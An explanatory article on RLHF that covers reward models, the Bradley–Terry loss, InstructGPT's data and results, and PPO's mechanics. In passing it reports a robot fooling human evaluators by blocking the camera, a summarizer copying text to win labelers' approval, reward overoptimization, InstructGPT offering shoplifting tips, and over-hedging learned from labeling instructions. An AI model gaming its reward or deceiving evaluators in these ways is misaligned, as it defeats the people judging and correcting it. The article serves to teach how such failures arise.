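# Training language models with a reward model and PPO: how the pipeline works and where it fails

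## What a reward model and PPO are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on a reward derived from people's judgments of its outputs. In its classical form for language models, people compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one stage among several, since developers also train their models on example answers and by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check (Lambert, 2026, *RLHF Book*).

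### Why predicting text is not enough

Pretraining adjusts a language model, over an enormous collection of documents, to give high probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The model picks up grammar and many facts this way, but not the habit of answering questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B, fresh from pretraining, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with scraps of news and calendar trivia, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

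One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the same kind of training on better text, in the form of example responses often written by people for the purpose. It works well enough that RLHF usually begins with it, but the objective is still imitation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a different choice of synonym, since both are just tokens that differ from the example, and that it rewards the model for imitating bad examples as well as good ones. The examples also show the model only what to write, not which of its own responses to avoid.

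Reinforcement learning can supply what is missing because it trains the system on its own attempts. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The difficulty is finding a source for the reward.

A programmer could write a rule to compute the reward. For summaries, a well-known rule is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Critics have long complained that it tracks human judgment poorly, and when Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries for ROUGE and for a learned reward, people preferred the results of the learned reward. The same problem arises outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can recognize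 a clean table, but nobody knows how to express either goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation tends to reward behavior that fits the formula without achieving the goal.

People could score every response themselves if there were fewer of them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used two million responses in a single training run. At five seconds each, reading them would take about 2,800 hours, training would have to wait for the readers, and a second run would require the same work again. The researchers collected at most 60,000 human judgments for any one model. A reward model learns from those judgments how to score all two million responses.

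### The parts of the pipeline

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt (the text a user supplies).

Preference data record a prompt, two or more responses to it, and which response a person preferred. Choosing between responses avoids most of the problems with scoring them out of ten. Scores would seem to carry more information, and Ziegler and colleagues tried them first. But two good labelers (the people hired to judge responses) often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output.

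The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to score the preferred response in each pair higher than the other.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert's chapter on rejection sampling, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first. Because the policy doesn't change, it has to generate n responses every time someone uses it. PPO instead does the heavy computation once, during training, after which a single response from the policy should already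 score highly.

Developers also worry about how far reinforcement learning moves the policy. To track this, they freeze a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and compare the two by their KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. KL divergence is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, with each outcome weighted by its new probability.

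Suppose that at some point in a response the reference model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and that after some training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

in units called nats. Had the policy not moved, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm 0, and the divergence 0. The divergences of successive tokens add up, so 24 shifts of this size come to nearly 9 nats. That is a realistic amount: Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats when they trained a model to continue stories cheerfully, 24 tokens at a time.

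They kept it there with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and ρ the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes π for moving away from ρ. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text for which the scores are meaningful, and it makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a few stock responses. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier of positive reviews as the reward, it ended up producing strings of "easily easily easily" and similar nonsense.

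### One prompt through the loop

Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as typical of the prompts their users wrote. The responses to this prompt below, and their scores, are invented for illustration.

After SFT, the policy generates two responses to the prompt. Response A makes five concrete suggestions, such as asking for a project in another department. Response B repeats "think positively" in five different wordings. A labeler reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses, and the labeler's choice make up one item of preference data.

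Before training, the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.4, even though A is the preferred response. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise A's score relative to B's, and does the same for the preferred response in tens of thousands of comparisons on other prompts. Each comparison changes the weights very little. After training, the model scores A at 1.1 and B at −0.3, and it can also score any other response to any other prompt.

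Partway through reinforcement learning, the same prompt comes up, and the policy writes response C, which opens with a sympathetic sentence and then makes five suggestions. The reward model scores C at 0.9 without any person reading it. The policy is now three times as likely as the reference model to write C. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.11, which leaves a reward of 0.79. If responses to this prompt have been earning about 0.5, C did better than expected, and PPO makes its tokens slightly more probable. A response that earned 0.2 would have become less probable. PPO also limits how much any one update can gain from changing the policy, so the change is small.

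This training is called indirect because human preferences are used to train the reward model, and the reward model's scores are then used to train the policy. The labeler had a reason for preferring A, perhaps that a person could act on its suggestions. But the reward model was trained only on the choice, without the reason, and the policy was updated using only the 0.9. Suppose that preferred responses in the data happened to have sympathetic openings, and that C got its score because of its first sentence. The update would have been the same, but it would have moved the policy a small step towards sympathy and none towards usable advice. In the system that Ouyang and colleagues built, the 31,000 prompts for the PPO stage had no human labels.

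Developers can bring human judgment back into training by having people compare the updated policy's responses, retraining the reward model on those comparisons, and running PPO again. How often they need to do this was a question from the beginning.

### From backflips to summaries

The loop is older than its use on language models. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, without giving the learning system the game score or the robots' usual reward. A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. At the same time, the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, a program picked pairs of clips to show to a person, and a network called the reward predictor learned from the choices collected so far.

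With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but fell well short on others. It never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. More tellingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which no reward function was available, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run, so human feedback was no longer the overwhelming expense.

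Two failures from this work also appear in language models. In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. A program that knew the true score supplied these comparisons, so careless labelers did not cause the failure. The policy's behavior changed as it learned, but the predictor had been fitted to early clips and captured only part of what mattered. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post about the project, describes the second failure, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators.

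Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They replaced the earlier reinforcement learning algorithms with PPO and added the KL penalty. Labelers saw four responses at a time and picked the best. The style tasks were to continue a story cheerfully or with vivid physical description. For these, 5,000 choices were enough for labelers to prefer the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

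OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarization model trained on 60,000 choices by human labelers. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but the model was mostly copying. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries came whole from the source. The researchers thought labelers favored copying partly because the instructions penalized inaccuracy without mentioning copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate, and partly because copied sentences are quick to check. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's news summaries themselves, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model with supervised fine-tuning alone. Still, they had not wanted to teach copying, and they concluded that the model had matched the labelers' preferences, which did not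 always match their own.

The labelers also didn't always agree with each other. When two of them each picked one of four summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the task.

An accident in the same project shows that the optimizer maximizes whatever reward it is given, even a wrong one. A programming error flipped the sign of the reward and, with it, the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy was trained to produce the worst-rated text while staying fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and overnight, while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

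### Where errors can enter

Errors can enter this pipeline at five places.

1. The human judgments. Labelers can be hurried or mistaken, can disagree with one another, and can sincerely prefer something that the developers did not intend or that does the user no good.
2. The fit of the reward model. Many different scoring functions agree with the same finite set of comparisons, and training may arrive at one that relies on a feature which merely tends to accompany good responses.
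3. Responses unlike the training data. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of response that nobody compared.
4. The use of one number. Accuracy, kindness, caution and brevity all go into a single score, which fixes a trade-off between them that nobody may have chosen.
5. The optimizer. PPO looks for high scores, and if it pushes hard enough it will find responses that the reward model overrates, until real quality falls while the score still climbs (overoptimization). It can also do too little, and learn slowly from scores that rank the responses correctly.

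## InstructGPT (2022): from human rankings to a reward model

InstructGPT was a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and described in March 2022. Earlier projects had applied the pipeline to one kind of task at a time, such as summarizing Reddit posts, but InstructGPT applied it to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. Ouyang and colleagues described the work in enough detail to show how the labelers' judgments were turned into the reward that PPO later maximized.

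### Forty labelers and three sets of prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the data partly reflects the researchers' own preferences.

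Most of the prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The labelers wrote the first batch themselves, because the first version had no customers yet and people seldom wrote plain instructions to GPT-3. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and never put the same user's prompts in both the training and the test data. About 96% of the data was in English.

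| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was what the researchers really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on judgments that followed different priorities from the ones used to evaluate the finished system. The effect was visible when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught and the largest InstructGPT model offered tips.

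### From a ranking to pairs

For each prompt in the reward model's data, a labeler saw between four and nine responses, rated each one from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. The reward model learned from the rankings.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. OpenAI had labelers rank responses because this yields comparisons faster than showing labelers one pair at a time. After dropping the pairs labelers marked as tied, it still had roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

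These pairs are not independent, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it could update the model on the same response eight times. The reward model overfitted, fitting the responses in its training data at the expense of new ones. The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step. The model then had to process each of the nine responses only once, and all 36 comparisons could be calculated from the nine scores. This took much less computing and improved accuracy on comparisons that the model had not trained on.

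OpenAI used a single reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to train policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might fit the data better, but its training was unstable. It would also have made PPO require far more compute, because PPO needs a value model as well, and OpenAI initialized that from a copy of the reward model.

### The loss

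To train the reward model, OpenAI needed a loss: a number that is high when the scores conflict with the labelers' choices and low when they fit. The loss it used comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for contests between two competitors that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. Each competitor has a positive strength p, and the chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

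P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A player of strength 3 should beat a player of strength 1 three times out of four. Chess ratings use an equivalent formula on a different scale.

For language models, the competitors are two responses to the same prompt, and the labeler decides the winner. A reward model's score r can be negative, and a strength cannot, so let the strength be eʳ. Write r_w for the score of the response that the labeler preferred and r_l for the score of the other. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's strength gives

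P(w preferred to l) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and that difference is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will prefer the first response.

The best scores are the ones that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are treated as independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor for each pair. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum that training can minimize, in which each pair contributes −ln σ(r_w − r_l). For a prompt with K ranked responses, the loss is the average over all its pairs:

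loss = − [1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose a labeler ranks three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5.

| Pair | Score difference | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The mean loss is about 0.20. If the labeler had preferred C to A, the loss for that pair alone would have been 2.58, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a narrow success. Training pushes the scores in each pair further apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability in the third column. That strength is 0.27 for A and B, whose scores are close, and 0.08 for A and C.

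If every labeler preferred A to B, the loss would keep falling as A's score rose further above B's, without ever reaching zero. When labelers disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap. For example, if 73% of labelers prefer A, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.0 more than B.

Adding 10 to every score gives A, B and C 12.0, 11.0 and 9.5, but the differences are still 1.0, 2.5 and 1.5, and the loss is still 0.20. The comparisons fit both sets of scores equally well, so a score of 2.0 doesn't mean that a response is good, nor −0.5 that it is bad. Before starting PPO, OpenAI shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labelers' example responses averaged 0, a convention that added no information. The differences do carry meaning. Doubling every score would double the differences and raise the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A to B from 0.73 to 0.88.

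Labelers compared only responses to the same prompt, so the loss would also stay the same if one prompt's responses all gained 10 points and another's all gained 3. If a poem scores 1.0 and an answer about taxes scores 2.0, labelers would not necessarily think the tax answer is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, using another reward model in place of human labelers. These comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did, and they helped most when the responses to each prompt were very similar. However, people might have trouble comparing a poem with tax advice, which a simulated labeler can do easily.

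### Two meanings of "regression"

InstructGPT's reward model outputs a number, but it was trained on labelers' choices between responses, not on numerical scores. Logistic regression is the method that fits probabilities to such choices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes reward modeling as training a binary classifier with a logistic regression loss.

Training a reward model on comparisons is almost literally logistic regression. The model's last layer computes a weighted sum of features that the network has extracted from the prompt and response. The difference between two scores is therefore the same weighted sum applied to the difference between two sets of features, and logistic regression applies σ to exactly such a sum. Unlike a textbook logistic regression, which takes its features as given, a reward model learns the features as well as the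 weights.

By a "regression reward model", however, researchers generally mean one that learns from ratings. For *HelpSteer* (2023), contractors rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model can learn to predict such ratings by minimizing the squared error, (r − a)², where r is the model's prediction and a is the human rating. If the rating is 4 and the model predicts 3.5, the loss is 0.25. Adding 10 to the prediction raises the loss to 90.25. This loss gives the scores a fixed zero and unit, so a 3.5 is meant to represent the same level of helpfulness on every prompt. A model can also predict each of the five qualities separately, whereas a single preference combines them.

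Ratings lose fine distinctions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences between pairs of responses that already had helpfulness ratings. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, labelers consistently preferred one response. A reward model trained with squared error on the ratings learns to score such a pair equally, while one trained with the pairwise loss can learn which response is better.

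Ratings also require everyone to use the scale in the same way. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters' agreement on helpfulness was at first 0.465 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Better procedures and filtering raised it to 0.791, but the project excluded about half of the ratings it collected. Agreement on the preferences that Wang and colleagues gathered rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after they set aside outlying labels and dropped pairs that had no clear winner or on which labelers differed widely. Both final figures cover only the data that remained, so they are weak evidence of how well people agree on an ordinary pair of responses.

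Ratings and comparisons can contradict each other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate responses individually from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between two responses or call them equal. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the choice differed from the order implied by the ratings. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict because it includes cases where one method produced a tie and the other a slight preference. Part of the conflict is also noise, since even on the choices alone, people matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. But some of it seemed systematic, because people rated denser responses higher but favored accuracy when they compared two side by side.

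The evidence is mixed on whether ratings or pairwise preferences make the better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model both ways and measured how often it picked the better of two responses on a standard benchmark. It scored 93.0 with helpfulness ratings and 91.5 with the ordinary pairwise loss. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 3 for "much better") raised the pairwise score to 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on weighted preferences raised it to 93.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a large advantage for ratings on the same data across many starting models, although the preference version of that data leaves out pairs that labelers could not tell apart. The conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) nonetheless learn from preferences,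 with the weighted loss.

Multiplying the loss by 3 for a strong preference is a guess about how people use such words. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced the guess with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Their model still computes the difference between two scores, but it also learns how large that difference must be before labelers say "better" instead of "slightly better". It performed as well as or better than models with hand-set weights, and it predicted the strength of a preference to within one category about 85% of the time. As with the pairwise loss, adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so graded preferences provide information about the gaps between scores but don't set a zero point.

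### Labeler agreement and measured accuracy

Developers test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training and count how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Since most comparisons had a label from only one person, even a perfect reward model would have appeared to make many mistakes.

The reward model's maximum possible accuracy could have been higher than 72.6%, the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. Suppose that on every pair of responses, a share q of labelers would choose the more popular one. Two labelers picked at random agree if both choose it or both choose the other, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². For this to equal 0.726, q must be about 0.84. A reward model that always favored the more popular response would then match a single labeler about 84% of the time.

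But disagreement may be concentrated in the hard cases. If all labelers agreed on 45% of the pairs and were evenly split on the rest, two of them would still agree about 73% of the time. No reward model could do better than chance on the evenly split pairs, so its best possible accuracy would also be about 73%. Any other spread of disagreement gives a limit between these two limits, provided that the labelers judge independently and the test pairs resemble those on which OpenAI measured agreement.

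To measure the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained a model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, which is about how often labelers agreed with each other, and those of held-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy. This small drop of about three points is good evidence that the models had not merely learned the habits of particular labelers, although all five groups came from the same screened pool.

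With 72.4% accuracy, the reward model could have had little room to improve, or it could have been wrong on many pairs where most labelers would have agreed. Several labels per pair would distinguish these cases, but OpenAI had mostly bought only one to save money. In the earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise that more labels would average out. The researchers' agreement with each other also rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that people often disagreed because one of them had missed something, though discussion may also have pushed them to conform.

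Noisy labels harm training less than they harm measurement. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer A to B, and careless work flips a fifth of all labels at random. Then 68% of the recorded labels still favor A, so the reward model should still learn to score A higher, but by a smaller margin. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that deliberately flipping labels left reward models' performance unchanged up to a point, across several datasets and model sizes. Stiennon and colleagues likewise gained nothing by excluding the labelers with the worst agreement, and they found it better to include even low-confidence labels than to omit them. This tolerance applies to random errors. If most labelers share a mistake, the reward model learns it, and its measured accuracy goes up.

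### What the full pipeline achieved

OpenAI then trained the SFT models with PPO. On prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

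The reward model accounted for only part of the 85%. GPT-3 often failed because its prompt didn't indicate that the text was an instruction to follow. When OpenAI added a few examples of instruction-following to GPT-3's prompt, labelers preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter model with SFT alone 73.4 ± 2% of the time, which is the best measure of what the human rankings added beyond the example responses.

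The judges in these tests had also supplied the training data, so OpenAI hired other labelers who had not produced any of it or taken the screening test. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original judges did. The test prompts had been written for InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

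Labelers also checked responses for invented facts in closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where a response should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these responses and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

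InstructGPT's labeling instructions may have caused it to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. They suspected that labelers had therefore tended to favor hedging, and that the reward model had learned to score it highly even when the answer was obvious.

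PPO also made the model worse at some tasks GPT-3 had done well. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP ask questions about a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
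| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax. They worried that if training a model to follow instructions weakened its other abilities, developers would be tempted to use models without that training. To limit the losses, they continued some of the pretraining during PPO. At each step they computed one update to raise the reward and another to improve the prediction of pretraining text, and applied both. They used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated, which doubled the training time. The last column of the table shows the effect. Labelers liked the resulting models about as well as those trained with PPO alone, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to the version with the pretraining updates.

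The researchers also tried a simpler approach on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a stronger KL penalty to hold the policy closer to the original GPT-3. Even at a hundred times the usual strength, the penalty did not restore the lost performance, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which contain little that resembles these benchmarks, while the pretraining text covers far more.

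Adding pretraining updates to PPO did not recover all of the lost performance. On DROP, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1, and the model with pretraining updates 15.2. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest model with pretraining updates did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, while the other PPO models all did better. The researchers also warned that mixing in pretraining text could bring back some of the undesirable behavior it contains.

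## PPO and ReMax (2023): training the language model on the scores

Once a reward model can score responses, training needs an algorithm that uses those scores to update the policy's weights. OpenAI used PPO for this step in InstructGPT. PPO works, but it requires another large network, the value model, and has many settings to tune. ReMax (2023) got similar results without a value model, and GRPO, now a popular alternative to PPO, also leaves it out.

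### From a score to a change in the weights

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would change the final result. Backpropagation can't trace the reward model's score back through the response and into the policy, even though both models are neural networks, because the response is sampled at random. The policy computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one token using those probabilities. If a small change in a weight raises the probability of "coffee" from 0.30 to 0.31, the response will usually be the same as before, and occasionally it will contain a different word. The score of a sampled response therefore either stays the same or changes abruptly, so it has no useful derivative with respect to the weight.

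The average score does change gradually. If the policy writes response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), the average is

J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The probabilities vary smoothly with the policy's weights, and r(x, y) is just a fixed number attached to each response, so nobody needs to differentiate the reward model. There are far too many responses to add up, but a piece of algebra turns the derivative into something that sampling can estimate. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and

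∇J = Σ ∇π(y|x) r(x, y) = Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) r(x, y)

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can sample a response, compute the change in the weights that would make it more probable, and multiply that change by the score. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, A with a score of 3 and B with a score of 1, and a single weight θ that gives A the probability σ(θ). When the two are equally likely, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Sampling A gives an estimate of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and sampling B gives −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The average is 0.5, the correct slope, but half the samples move θ in the wrong direction. If both scores were 10 points higher, the estimates would be 6.5 and −5.5, which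 still average 0.5 but are much noisier. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves this added constant arbitrary.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline from the score. With a baseline of 2, sampling A gives 0.5 × 1 and sampling B gives −0.5 × (−1), so every sample yields the correct 0.5. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response never changes the average, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0. The score minus the baseline estimates the advantage. PPO, ReMax and GRPO differ mainly in how they get the baseline.

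### One iteration of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, each token is an action, which the policy chooses based on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The settings below come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's system for summarizing Reddit posts, using open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

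At the start of each iteration, the policy samples a response to each of 512 prompts, and the program records the probability of every sampled token. The reward model then gives each finished response one score.

Next, the program subtracts the KL penalty. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty divides exactly among the tokens. Take a response of three tokens whose log-ratios, log(π/ρ), are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a KL weight β of 0.1 and a final score of 1.5, the rewards are

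- first token: −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05
- second token: −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02
- third token: 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.49

They add up to 1.42, the score minus the penalty for the whole response. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the log-ratio is negative and the token gets a small bonus. But the average penalty over all the policy's responses can't fall below zero.

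The value model then predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in the response. Suppose it predicts 0.90 before the first token, 1.20 after the first token and 1.10 after the second. For each token, the program computes the temporal-difference error, which is the token's reward plus the prediction after the token minus the prediction before it.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Error | Advantage |
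|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 1.20 | 1.10 | −0.12 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The last column uses generalized advantage estimation, in which each token's advantage is its own error plus λ times the advantage of the next token. With λ at 0.95, the second token gets −0.12 + 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.25. The value model's estimate fell slightly after this token, but the response turned out well, so the token gets some of the credit.

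*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that λ trades bias against noise. At λ = 0, the three advantages would equal the errors, 0.25, −0.12 and 0.39, and a mistaken prediction would directly distort the training. At λ = 1, they would be 0.52, 0.27 and 0.39, each being the reward the response went on to earn minus the prediction. The predictions then serve only as a baseline and add no bias, but each token's advantage includes all the noise from the tokens after it.

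Finally, PPO updates the policy. Sampling is slow, so PPO uses each batch several times, four in this setup. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of this with a ratio for each token, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The ratio starts at 1. For each token with advantage A, training raises the average of

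min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip range ε is usually 0.2, so the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

Suppose a token's ratio has reached 1.3. If its advantage is +2, the first term is 2.6 and the second is 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. Making the token more probable would not change the minimum, so the gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4, so the minimum is −2.6. This value still depends on the ratio, so the gradient is nonzero and lowers the token's probability. The asymmetry is deliberate, because it lets PPO correct the probability of a token with a negative advantage when updates for other tokens have raised it. At a ratio of 0.7, the cases are reversed. The minimum is fixed at −1.6 if the advantage is −2, but if the advantage is +2,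 the minimum is 1.4 and still has a gradient.

Even with clipping, updates for other tokens can push a token's ratio past 1.2. But clipping made a large difference in the original experiments, where Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, it averaged −0.39, mostly because it ended up far worse than random on one task. The policies were tiny networks, so these numbers don't carry over to language models, but reusing a batch without any restraint is dangerous there too.

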